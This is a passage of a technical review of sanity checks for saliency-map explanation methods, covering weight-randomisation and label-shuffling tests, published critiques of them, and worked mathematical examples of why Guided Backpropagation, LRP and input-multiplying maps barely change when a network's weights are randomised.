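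Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary of the paper suggests. Its maps changed visibly, but on Inception v3 their SSIM scores stayed in the same high range as those of the two methods that failed. A researcher who relied on SSIM alone might have rejected Grad-CAM.

The shape of a bird was still recognisable in the gradient times input and Integrated Gradients maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. SSIM, HOG similarity and absolute rank correlation all reflected this resemblance. But the signed rank correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random, as it did for the plain gradient.

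The absolute and signed rank correlations can disagree. Suppose four pixels have brightness 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the trained network has a gradient of 1 at each of them. Gradient times input gives (1, 2, 3, 4). If random weights change the gradient to (−1, 1, 1, −1), the map becomes (−1, 2, 3, −4). The two maps have the same absolute values, so their absolute correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, the ranks change from (1, 2, 3, 4) to (2, 3, 4, 1), the squared rank differences add up to 12, and the signed correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2.

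Pixel brightness is a factor in both maps whatever the weights are, while the signs depend on the network. A heatmap of absolute values mostly shows the brightness.

### Dropped signs and black pixels

The first version of these results appeared in a workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It reported that random and trained networks produced similar explanations, using only rank correlation to measure similarity. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), who had helped invent Integrated Gradients, defended it in *A Note about*. Their reply covered only that method and MNIST.

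They first objected to taking the absolute values of the scores. In Integrated Gradients, a negative score means that a pixel lowered the class score relative to the reference, so dropping the sign mixes evidence for the class with evidence against it. When they kept the signs, the correlation on 50 MNIST images fell to zero as the weights became random. In the maps of a handwritten 8, parts of the strokes changed from positive to negative.

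Their other objection concerns the black pixels, which always score zero when the reference is black. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and all of them tie for last place in both maps. If a share *z* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other scores are random positive numbers, the expected rank correlation for a large image is approximately

$$\rho \approx \frac{3z}{3z+(1-z)^2}$$

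This gives 0.86 when half of the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. Sundararajan and Taly also found values above 0.8 in a simulation with half of the pixels at zero. The inflation disappears if the scores keep their signs, because the zeros then fall in the middle of the ranking, with random scores on both sides.

They also computed the absolute correlation over the non-black pixels only. It dropped sharply when the output layer became random, then levelled off at about 0.4. To explain the remaining 0.4, they multiplied the same images by two independent sets of random numbers and correlated the results, getting 0.424. In magnitude, the trained network's map was about as similar to the random network's map as two random maps of the same image are to each other. This is a better control than a map of pure noise because it includes the similarity that comes from the image.

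The later paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, answers the first objection by reporting signed correlations as well as absolute ones. The second objection matters less for photographs, which have far fewer pure black pixels. Both papers tested photographs, and the bird still remained visible in the maps. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people look at the pictures rather than the numbers, and that careless drawing can lose information. Signed scores from Integrated Gradients depend on the weights, but a heatmap of their absolute values can hide this dependence. Neither objection accounts for the failure of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same on photographs too.

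### How far the result depends on the task

A trained MNIST network uses the digit because the image contains nothing else, and a random network may also respond most strongly to the digit. Their saliency maps would then look alike even if the saliency method described both networks correctly. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that standard image datasets make this likely because a typical photograph shows one centred object that determines the label.

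They describe the problem with a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. The graph has four variables: the task *T*, the image *X*, the choice *M* between a trained and a random network, and the saliency map *E*. The map depends on the image and the network, so arrows run from *X* and *M* to *E*. The task determines what the trained network learns and which images it sees, so arrows also run from *T* to *M* and *X*.

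The network can thus be associated with the map by a second route, *M* ← *T* → *X* → *E*, which Yona and Greenfeld call a back-door path. They regard this as confounding, in which a common cause distorts a comparison. To remove it, they compute the effect of training separately for each task and take a weighted average:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(E(x;M_t) - E(x;M')\big)\,\Pr(T=t \mid X=x)$$

Here *M_t* is a network trained on task *t*, and *M′* is a random one. Adebayo and colleagues in effect included only natural tasks in this sum.

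"Confounding" is the wrong word, however, because the task changes the size of the effect without biasing the estimate. The original test gives both networks the same image, and holding *X* fixed already blocks the back-door path. The researchers also set the weights themselves, so nothing else determines which network is random. The practical point still holds, because a method may show almost no effect on one task and a large one on another.

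Yona and Greenfeld built tasks that a trained network should solve using a part of the image that a random network would not single out. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of some MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. On ordinary digits, its Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from those of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle or a circle to some digits. They trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the added shape, each to 99% accuracy, and each network's maps highlighted the object it was trained to identify.

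They also placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon. The label always described the photograph from one group of five classes, which included espresso. The photograph from the other group, which included baboon, was irrelevant. A ResNet-18 reached about 77% accuracy. Its Guided Backpropagation maps highlighted the espresso, while those of a network with random weights highlighted both photographs. Plain gradient maps showed the same difference.

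These experiments refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation ignores the weights altogether. The evidence is a set of example maps without similarity scores, so it doesn't show how large or reliable the effect is. It also doesn't help someone with an ordinary classifier and one object per photograph, because the maps of trained and random networks still look nearly the same in that case. Yona and Greenfeld conclude more generally that the test can't be used to choose between the two methods if both pass on suitable tasks, which seems right.

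The result also depends on the type of network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested three detectors, which locate and name objects in photographs. They looked for six visual signs of change in the maps and combined them into a score of up to 7. Guided Backpropagation scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0, 5 on SSD and 1 on Faster R-CNN. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so the extra block that distinguishes Guided Backpropagation from the plain gradient never applies, and the two methods behave alike.

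The scores are subjective and come from only 15 detections. Padmanabhan and colleagues are also inconsistent about what counts as passing. They conclude at one point that every method passes because the maps changed, but elsewhere they say Faster R-CNN fails. On that detector, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern that raised SSIM, even though the pattern shifted across the image.

### What survives when the top layers are random

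Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. In one, they blurred the patches that each map ranked highest and measured how far the network's prediction fell. Here Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients. In the other, the weight-randomisation test, Guided Backpropagation had ranked below all three.

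They trace part of the contradiction to the order in which the layers become random. In the middle of a cascade, the network consists of lower layers *φ* with their learned weights and upper layers *g* with random weights *θ*:

$$f(x,\theta) = g(\phi(x),\theta)$$

If *φ* does not respond to a pixel, *g* cannot respond to it either, whatever its weights. A faithful map must then give that pixel a score near zero before and after randomisation, which makes the two maps more similar. Binder and colleagues kept the learned weights of VGG-16 up to layer 12 and randomised the rest with five seeds. In the LRP maps, a lake and some grass stayed unimportant throughout, while the outline of a fish and a golf flagstick remained visible.

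Large values in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose each of the activations in a set *L* is at least *K* times as large as any in a set *S*, and a unit in the next layer combines them with random normal weights. If the large activations together make a positive contribution, the probability that the small ones together contribute more is at most

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(K\sqrt{\frac{|L|}{|S|}}\right)$$

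where |*L*| and |*S*| are the sizes of the sets. With equal numbers and *K* = 10, this is about 3%. If the small activations outnumber the large ones by 100 to 1, it rises to 25%. The proof covers a single unit, and the VGG-16 maps suggest that something similar happens in a whole network.

Randomising one layer barely changes the output of some networks. A ResNet has skip connections, which carry values past a group of layers and add them to the group's output. Binder and colleagues randomised one layer near the top of a ResNet-34 and found that the scores for the thousand classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores. The LRP map hardly changed, because most of it came through the skip connection. A faithful map should change little in this case, and one that changed completely would be misleading.

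These arguments apply best while part of the network still has its learned weights. They do not explain the X-ray example, in which Guided Backpropagation produced the same picture after every weight had been randomized. Adebayo and colleagues continued their cascade until every weight was random, so their verdict on the method doesn't depend on the intermediate stages. The arguments are a stronger objection to comparing methods by how quickly their scores fall during the cascade.

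### Noisy maps get good scores

The other part of the contradiction comes from the similarity scores. SSIM and rank correlation both depend on how two maps vary together. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would get an almost perfect result on the test while explaining nothing, because its maps before and after randomisation would have a covariance of about zero. Binder and colleagues prove that, among maps with fixed averages and no negative covariance, zero covariance gives the lowest SSIM, and they prove a similar result for rank correlation.

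Noise can also make a method that ignores the weights seem to depend on them. Suppose each map is the sum of a fixed picture with variance *s* and unrelated noise with variance *v*. The ordinary correlation between the maps of two networks is *s*/(*s* + *v*). With equal amounts of picture and noise, the correlation is only 0.5, even though the picture doesn't depend on the network.

Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from one input to the next that they resemble noise, which may give gradient methods an advantage in this test. The same weights and input always produce the same gradient, so a change in the map is evidence that the map depends on the weights. But that dependence may have little to do with what the network learned. A random number generator seeded with the weights would also produce a different heatmap when the weights changed.

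Binder and colleagues accept that a saliency map should respond to the model's weights. But they recommend the test only as a yes-or-no check of whether randomisation has any effect, and advise against using it to rank the methods that pass. This fits the original argument better than ranking does, since Adebayo and colleagues proposed the test to rule methods out.

### Two revised versions of the test

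Hedström and colleagues tried to repair the test, first by randomising from the input layer upwards, so that the later layers no longer receive the learned features. Every method's explanations then changed more quickly, and the differences between methods shrank. Guided Backpropagation, which had seemed almost unaffected by top-down randomisation, now responded more, but the ranking of the methods changed only slightly. Both orders also end with every weight random, so the order can affect only the stages in between.

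Their first revised test reduces the noise by averaging each map over *N* noisy copies of the input before comparing:

$$q_{\text{smooth}} = \text{sim}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+\eta_i;f),\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}E(x+\eta_i;\hat f)\right)$$

Here *f* is the trained network, *f̂* the randomised one, *ηᵢ* the added noise, and "sim" a similarity score such as SSIM. The results stabilised at around *N* = 50. Averaging made the maps from before and after randomisation look much more similar for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but had almost no effect for Guided Backpropagation.

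This would be expected if noise had inflated the gradient methods' scores, but averaging had only a small effect on the comparison. With bottom-up randomisation, the largest SSIM gap between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Hedström and colleagues also point out that the noise is a property of the method. Someone who uses the plain gradient sees the noisy map, so a test of the averaged version may not describe what they get.

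The second revised test replaces the similarity score with a measure of complexity. It sorts a map's scores into *B* bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where *pᵢ* is the share of pixels in bin *i*:

$$\xi(E) = -\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_i\log p_i$$

The entropy is low when most pixels have similar scores and high when the scores spread evenly over the bins. The result of the test is the relative rise in entropy after every weight has become random:

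$$q_{\text{entropy}} = \frac{\xi(\hat E)-\xi(E)}{\xi(E)}$$

If 90% of the pixels in the original map fall into one bin and 10% into another, its entropy is 0.325 using natural logarithms. If the random network's map spreads evenly over four bins, its entropy is 1.386, and the result is (1.386 − 0.325)/0.325, or about 3.3. A positive result means that the map has become more disordered, which Hedström and colleagues expect when the network's output also becomes more disordered. A map of pure noise has the same entropy before and after randomization, so it gets a score near zero instead of a perfect one.

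The drawback is that a histogram contains no positions. If the highlighted area moved from a bird's head to the opposite corner of the photograph, the entropy might not change, and the method would appear to ignore the weights. The test also relies on the assumption that a random network's map should be more complex, which may not be true for a coarse method such as Grad-CAM.

The rankings from this version differed considerably from those of the original test, and Guided Backpropagation moved above the gradient and SmoothGrad. No method ranked first across all networks and datasets. Random maps usually ranked low, but in some settings LRP, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked even lower. Every method's maps changed somewhat when the weights became random, so Hedström and colleagues count all the methods as passing the yes-or-no version.

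They also checked whether the tests themselves are reliable, meaning that their results stay stable under small disturbances and change under large ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, each revised version scored higher than the original in 12 of 16 settings. The gains were often small, and no version came close to 1. For one pair of methods on ResNet-18, the entropy version scored 0.577 and the original 0.576.

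### How similar are two trained networks?

A similarity score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without knowing what score the maps from two good networks would get. Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with random numbers, which shows how low a score can go. Training the same architecture twice on the same data, from different random starting weights, and comparing the two networks' maps would show how high a score to expect. Neither Adebayo and colleagues nor Hedström and colleagues report this comparison.

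The two trained networks would learn the same task but not exactly the same function, so even a faithful method could give somewhat different maps for them. If those maps have a similarity score of 0.9, a drop to 0.4 with random weights would be strong evidence that the map reflects what the network learned in training. If they score only 0.45, a score of 0.4 with random weights is much weaker evidence, because the map changes almost as much between two good networks as it does when the network has learned nothing.

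The difference between the two scores would also solve much of the noise problem. A method that returned random numbers would score about zero in both comparisons, and an edge detector would score 1 in both, so the difference would be about zero for either. Structure that comes from the image would tend to raise both scores. This test is more demanding than checking whether the map changes, and it requires at least one extra training run. A difference near zero would still need careful interpretation, because two trained networks might solve the task in different ways.

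With their five versions of VGG-16, Binder and colleagues changed the random seed only for the replacement weights. This shows whether the result depends on one unlucky draw of random weights, but not how much saliency maps vary between successful training runs.

### Uses of the test in 2025 and 2026

The review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists the test among the established measures of explanation quality and describes versions that randomise the whole network, single layers, or a sequence of layers starting from either end. Recent papers differ in how they score the result, and the choice of score can determine whether a method passes.

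*qZACH-ViT* (2026) tests a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and exchanges information between them. This model produces its own map as part of the prediction. After full randomisation, the map had a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original, where 1 means identical up to scale. But the patch rankings were negatively correlated, and the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance.

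Cosine similarity is high for almost any two smooth maps with only positive scores. If two unrelated maps have the same mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, their expected cosine similarity is about *μ*²/(*μ*² + *σ*²), which is 0.96 when *σ* is a fifth of *μ*. The rank correlation and the overlap of the top patches are better evidence, and both indicate that the map changed. Integrated Gradients had the lowest cosine similarity, at 0.628.

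*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite disagreement after randomising the last three layers of VGG-16. For the SplitLRP method, rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and HOG similarity at 0.99, while SSIM fell to between 0.45 and 0.56. A change of scale could produce this pattern. Multiplying every score by 2.5 leaves the ranks unchanged but lowers SSIM to about 0.48, if the constants in its formula are negligible. The drop in SSIM alone would therefore be weak evidence that SplitLRP had responded to the new weights.

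*Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM, citing the objections of Binder and colleagues, and reports absolute rank correlation and HOG similarity instead. Rank correlation has the same problem, since Binder and colleagues showed that noise lowers it too. The paper also drops the signs, which was Sundararajan and Taly's first objection.

Randomisation results are also hard to compare across models of different sizes. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) randomises ten layers chosen at random, including in pretrained vision transformers, and measures the change as one minus the absolute correlation between the saliency maps before and after. Ten layers may be most of a small network but a minor part of a large one, so the same procedure can damage some models more than others. Because the measure uses the absolute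 correlation, it also treats a map with all its signs reversed as unchanged.

A fully random network may respond so weakly to its input that there is little to explain. *GeoXplain* (2026) ran the test on Aurora, a large weather-forecasting model, with five random seeds for the complete randomisation. All the saliency methods passed, and the total strength of their maps fell almost to zero once the layers nearest the input were random. In *Playing the network backward*, the output of a completely random ResNet-50 no longer depended on which regions of the image were present, so LIME and a version of SHAP gave every region the same score. The paper set their similarity to zero by convention, and both methods therefore passed with the best possible score.

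## Why some maps barely change when the model does

When a bird is still visible in a saliency map made from random weights, the cause may lie in the method or in the network. Some methods multiply their scores by the image, and others alter the backward pass so that the upper layers lose their influence. In the network, convolutional layers can pick out edges even with random filters.

### Multiplying by the input

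Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT all multiply a quantity that depends on the network by one that depends only on the image. To isolate the image's effect, Adebayo and colleagues left out the network, multiplied a fixed image *x* by two random vectors *u* and *v*, and compared *x* ⊙ *u* with *x* ⊙ *v*. The image's structure dominated both products, especially when many pixels were zero.

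Take an image with five black pixels and three white ones, *x* = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1). Only the last three entries of *u* and *v* matter. Suppose they are (1, −2, 3) and (3, 2, −1). The absolute values of the two maps are

$$(0,0,0,0,0,1,2,3)\quad\text{and}\quad(0,0,0,0,0,3,2,1)$$

The maps rank the white pixels in exactly opposite orders, yet their rank correlation over the whole image is 0.875 because the black pixels tie for the lowest rank in both. Keeping the signs removes this inflation and gives a correlation of −0.34. A viewer who sees the object in such a map may wrongly credit the network with finding it.

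Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, computed Integrated Gradients with and without the factor *x* − *x′*. They randomised an Inception image network from the top down, with ten random draws for each layer. Without the factor, the maps looked random from the third layer onwards, and their SSIM with the original map was about half that of the maps computed with the factor. They recommend looking at both versions. Without the factor, though, the attribution scores no longer add up to the change in the class score.

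### Text behaves differently

The same researchers ran the test on BERT, a language model they had trained further to classify the sentiment of short sentences. Neither version of Integrated Gradients kept much resemblance to the original, with a median cosine similarity close to zero for both.

A word enters BERT as an embedding of several hundred numbers, so Integrated Gradients gives it several hundred scores, which the researchers add up to get one score per word. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative scores cancel. If the averaged gradients *gₖ* are independent random numbers with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*, a word's total score has

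$$\text{mean } 0,\qquad \text{standard deviation } \sigma\,\|x-x'\|$$

where ‖*x* − *x′*‖ is the distance between the word's embedding and the reference. The input therefore leaves a visible trace only if some words lie much further from the reference than others. Pixels differ far more, since many of them may be black.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues used SSIM for images and cosine similarity for text. The signed rank correlations they computed for the images also fell to about zero once the last layer was random, with or without the multiplier. Part of the difference between images and text may therefore come from the choice of score. The example maps agree with the numbers, but the averages cover only ten examples of each kind. The safest conclusion is that a failure on photographs does not predict a failure on sentences.

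### Why convolution picks out edges

The plain gradient involves no multiplication by the image, but it can trace outlines too. Adebayo and colleagues show this with a network that slides one 3 × 3 filter *w* over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$l(x)=\sum_{i,j}\max\big(0,(w*x)_{ij}\big),\qquad (w*x)_{ij}=\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1}w_{pq}\,x_{i-p,\,j-q}$$

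Away from the border, each pixel feeds into nine units. Pixel (*i*, *j*) enters the unit at (*i* + *p*, *j* + *q*) with weight *w_pq*, and that weight counts towards the gradient only if the unit is on. Let *a* be 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for one that is off. Then

$$\frac{\partial l}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1}a_{i+p,\,j+q}\,w_{pq}$$

In a uniform region of brightness *c* > 0, every unit receives *c* times the sum of the weights, so the units are all on or all off. The gradient is the same at every pixel inside the region, however bright the region is. At an edge, some of the nine units may be on and others off, which changes the gradient.

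A single row of pixels shows the effect. Let the filter have weights *w₋₁* = −2, *w₀* = 1 and *w₁* = 2, and let the brightness step up from 1 to 5:

| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Unit on? | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Gradient | 1 | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

(The row continues in both directions.) The gradient is 1 everywhere except near the step, although nobody trained the filter to find edges. But if the brightness steps down from 5 to 1 instead, all the units stay on and the gradient is 1 throughout, so that edge does not appear. Adebayo and colleagues are therefore a little too general when they say that edges have a distinct activation pattern. They offer the extension to many layers only as a conjecture.

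"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" compares the maps of an Inception v3 network with the output of an edge detector for three photographs. Guided Backpropagation and its variants produced the maps most similar to the detector's output, and their maps also changed least under randomisation. The paper also tests the network on a photograph with everything except the edges blacked out. The Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps looked much like those for the original photograph.

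The resemblance alone doesn't show that the maps are wrong, because a network might rely on outlines. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) cites earlier work in which image networks classified a cat shape filled with elephant texture as an elephant. For such a network, a neat outline of the cat would highlight the wrong evidence, yet a viewer who expects to see a cat could easily take it as confirmation.

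### Guided Backpropagation redraws the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that Guided Backpropagation approximately recovers the input from a network with random weights. Their network has *N* random filters, a ReLU and a layer of random output weights. For a small patch *y* of the image, the contribution to the map is proportional to

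$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,V_i)\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y>0]\;w_i$$

where *wᵢ* is a filter and *Vᵢ* is the weight from that filter's unit to the class score. Every filter that fires has a positive product with *y*, so it points at least partly in the same direction. When there are many filters, their sideways parts cancel and the parts along *y* add up. The sum therefore points towards *y*, whichever class the map is meant to explain.

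For example, take the patch *y* = (1, 0) and the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The first two fire. If their output weights are 1 and −1, the plain gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), at right angles to the patch. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signal and returns (1, 1), which is already closer to *y*. More filters would bring it closer still. (Strictly, the average recovers the direction of each patch but not its length, so a faint patch comes back as strongly as a vivid one.)

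Small filters make the image easier to recover. A 3 × 3 filter over three colours has 27 weights, and Nie and colleagues estimate that about a thousand such filters would bring the error below 0.1. A fully connected layer has to recover the whole image at once. Even with 70,000 hidden units and a 64 × 64 image, it produced a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

In the same random network, the plain gradient is close to pure noise. Each unit has its own random output weight, so the gradient varies from pixel to pixel even in a uniform region. The one-filter example showed edges because every unit there had the same output weight. Convolution alone therefore doesn't make a gradient map look like an edge map.

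After training, Guided Backpropagation recovers only part of the input image. In VGG-16, the early filters respond mainly to patches with edges and later ones filter out more of the background, so the map shows the object's outline. The upper layers add little to it. Nie and colleagues found almost the same map when only the convolutional layers had trained weights and the fully connected layers above them were random. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. This changed the gradient map considerably but hardly affected the Guided Backpropagation map.

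The early layers do matter, since randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. Sixt and colleagues report that they confirmed a bug in the code of Adebayo and colleagues, which kept the Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps identical when the early layers were randomised. This weakens the claim that these maps survive complete randomisation. The finding that they barely change when the upper layers are randomised still stands, because Sixt and colleagues reproduced it with other software.

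### How later layers lose their influence

Many versions of LRP fail for a different reason. One common version, LRP-α1β0, passes relevance down only along positive contributions. If *hᵢ* is the activation of lower unit *i*, *w_ij* its weight into upper unit *j*, and []⁺ turns negative numbers into zero, then

$$r_i=\sum_j \frac{[w_{ij}h_i]^+}{\sum_k [w_{kj}h_k]^+}\;r_j$$

Each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix with no negative entries, and the whole map is a product of such matrices applied to a vector *v* that selects the class. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one:

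$$C\approx c\,\gamma^{\top},\qquad Cv\approx(\gamma\cdot v)\,c$$

The result is a multiple of the same vector *c* for any *v*. Researchers rescale the map before drawing it, so the class and the upper layers can affect little more than the map's sign.

Suppose every layer has the matrix

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0.6&0.4\\0.4&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

If all the relevance starts on the first unit, (1, 0), it becomes (0.504, 0.496) after three layers. If it all starts on the second, (0, 1), it becomes (0.496, 0.504), so the two results are almost indistinguishable despite their opposite starting points. Negative entries in a layer's matrix can prevent this. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (1, 1) keeps perpendicular vectors perpendicular however often it is applied.

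Sixt and colleagues measured the effect in real networks. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with two random vectors, passed both down and computed the cosine similarity of the results. They used 200 images and five random vectors for each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a six-layer network.

| Method | Do random signals align? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-α1β0, Deep Taylor Decomposition, Excitation Backpropagation | Yes | Non-negative matrices, covered by the proof |
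| LRP with some negative relevance | Yes at common settings, less at α = 5, β = 4 on VGG-16 | Measured only |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Yes | Patterns share a dominant direction; no full proof for PatternAttribution |
| Guided Backpropagation, DeconvNet, RectGrad | Yes | Extra ReLU on the way back, so the proof does not apply |
| Basic LRP, equivalent to gradient times input | No | Follows the gradient |
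| DeepLIFT | No | Positive and negative relevance mix |

Apart from the exceptions in the table, the similarity reached at least 0.99. The maps also failed to distinguish between classes. On one photograph, LRP-α1β0 gave nearly identical maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel".

DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but it avoids this convergence because negative weights let each feed into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this mixing, the method converged as their theory predicted. This is strong evidence for the explanation because they changed only the suspected cause. But DeepLIFT normally also multiplies by the difference between the input and the reference, so the outline of the image can still appear in its maps.

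Other researchers had tried to make LRP more sensitive to the class, for example by subtracting the map for all other classes or by using basic LRP in the final layers. These changes helped, but Sixt and colleagues found that the convergence in the lower layers remained. On VGG-16, the upper layers could strengthen or weaken whole regions of the map but could not bring out different details.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers one explanation for why maps from Guided Backpropagation, RectGrad, LRP-α1β0 and Deep Taylor Decomposition barely change when the model does. All four methods discard negative terms during the backward pass, which turns the result towards the input, and alignment at each layer helps alignment at the next. Random weights don't need to be Gaussian, as long as they point in all directions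 equally. In VGG-16, weights drawn from a ring gave similar alignment to Gaussian ones, while weights drawn uniformly from a box gave weaker alignment.

Zheng and colleagues also set most of the upper weights to zero instead of randomising them, and the maps lost much of their content. They treat this as evidence against the rank-one theory, which they think predicts no change. But the theorem excludes matrices with columns of zeros or columns at right angles to each other, and zeroing most of the weights is likely to produce both. The result does show that maps that barely change when the weights are randomised can still change when the weights are altered in other ways.

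Zheng and colleagues found that maps from random networks aligned with the input better than maps from trained ones. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that these maps show the input information the model uses for its decision. A random network has learned nothing, so its map can match a photograph almost perfectly without explaining much about the network's decision.

### Letting the classes compete for pixels

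Gupta and Arora (2019), in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, tried to repair gradient times input by computing a map for every class. A pixel keeps its score for the chosen class only if that class wins it. If *sᵐ* is the pixel's score for class *m*, and *ℓ* is the chosen class, the new score is

$$E=\begin{cases}s^{\ell} & \text{if } s^{\ell}>0 \text{ and no } s^m \text{ is higher}\\ s^{\ell} & \text{if } s^{\ell}<0 \text{ and no } s^m \text{ is lower}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

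Competition between classes removes features that support many classes at once, such as the strokes of a handwritten 3 that also count towards a 5. On VGG-19, the map with competition went almost blank as soon as the output layer was randomized, while the bird stayed visible with ordinary gradient times input. Competition also removed much of the bird from LRP maps.

The rule produces the blank map because no class has an advantage in a random network. With *k* classes, Gupta and Arora put a pixel's chance of survival at 1/*k*, but a class can win by having either the highest or the lowest score, so the chance is closer to 2/*k*, or 0.2% with a thousand classes and 20% with ten. A trained network keeps more of its map because the gradient of the predicted class is more strongly correlated with the image. The surviving pixels are therefore evidence that training affected the map, but not that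 they are the right pixels.

Competition also changes what the map explains. Suppose a linear model adds up the scores of two pixels:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel A | 5 | 6 |
| Pixel B | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 9 | 7 |

The competitive map for "cat" assigns 0 to A and 4 to B. Yet setting A to zero would lower the cat score by 5, more than removing B would, so the map would mislead someone who read it as an account of the cat score. It better explains why the model chose cat over dog, because removing A would widen cat's lead and removing B would reverse the decision.

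Gupta and Arora judged their maps by eye, and did not test whether removing the surviving pixels changes the prediction. Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022) ran such tests on 1,000 photographs in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, but did not include the competitive method. When they deleted the top pixels first, a test where lower scores are better, ordinary gradient times input scored 0.42 and a random map scored 0.45. When they inserted the top pixels first, where higher scores are better, gradient times input scored 0.56 and the random map 0.45. Gradient times input, which the competitive method starts from, thus has only a modest advantage over chance, and it is still unknown whether competition increases that advantage. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) also reports that Integrated Gradients and gradient times input often do badly in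 tests of this kind, and suggests that multiplying by the pixel values may be one reason.

Comparisons between other methods don't settle whether those that pass the randomisation test tend to be more faithful. In *TSGB* (2021), Excitation Backpropagation, which converges, had a deletion score of 0.50, far worse than DeepLIFT's 0.16. But Sixt and colleagues point to a test that deletes the top pixels and retrains the network, where Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation both did worse than a random baseline. Guided Backpropagation did better than the plain gradient in Binder and colleagues' blurring test.

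## Changing the training data: shuffled labels and planted signals

Changing the training data allows more specific tests than comparing a trained network with one that has random weights. If researchers shuffle the labels, the network still learns, but nothing it learns connects the images with their correct classes. If they plant a signal that reveals the label, they know at least part of what the network should be using and can check whether the saliency map highlights it.

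### Training on shuffled labels

The label-randomisation test, also from Adebayo and colleagues, trains two networks with the same architecture on the same images, one with the true labels and the other with shuffled labels. The second network trains until its accuracy on the training set exceeds 95%. No pattern connects the images to the shuffled labels, so it can reach that accuracy only by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. The researchers then compare the two networks' maps for the same test images. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on shuffled diagnoses, it could not explain how scans relate to the correct diagnosis.

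They ran the test on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, with a small convolutional network and a fully connected one.

| Method | Map after training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | Changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changes and becomes more disconnected |
| Guided Backpropagation | Changes visibly, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Signs change, outline of the object remains |

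The outline in the last row may not be a fault. To memorise that one particular 0 carries the label 7, a network has to tell it apart from tens of thousands of other digits, which differ only in their strokes. A faithful map could therefore highlight the strokes for both networks. The signs should change, because there is no longer any reason for the strokes of a 0 to raise the score for "0", and the signs do change with these two methods. A heatmap of absolute values would hide this change, as it does with random weights.

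Passing the test is weak evidence too. As with the random-weights test, Adebayo and colleagues report no comparison between two properly trained networks. The test also can't show that a changed map highlights the right pixels, because nobody knows which pixels a memorising network uses to recognise each image.

### Pasting objects onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made photographs for which they knew which part mattered. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions into ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests, with 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations. One ResNet-50 learned to name the object and another learned to name the scene. Removing one part of the image at a time confirmed what each network relied on:

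| Test images | Accuracy of object network | Accuracy of scene network |
|---|---|---|
| Object on scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

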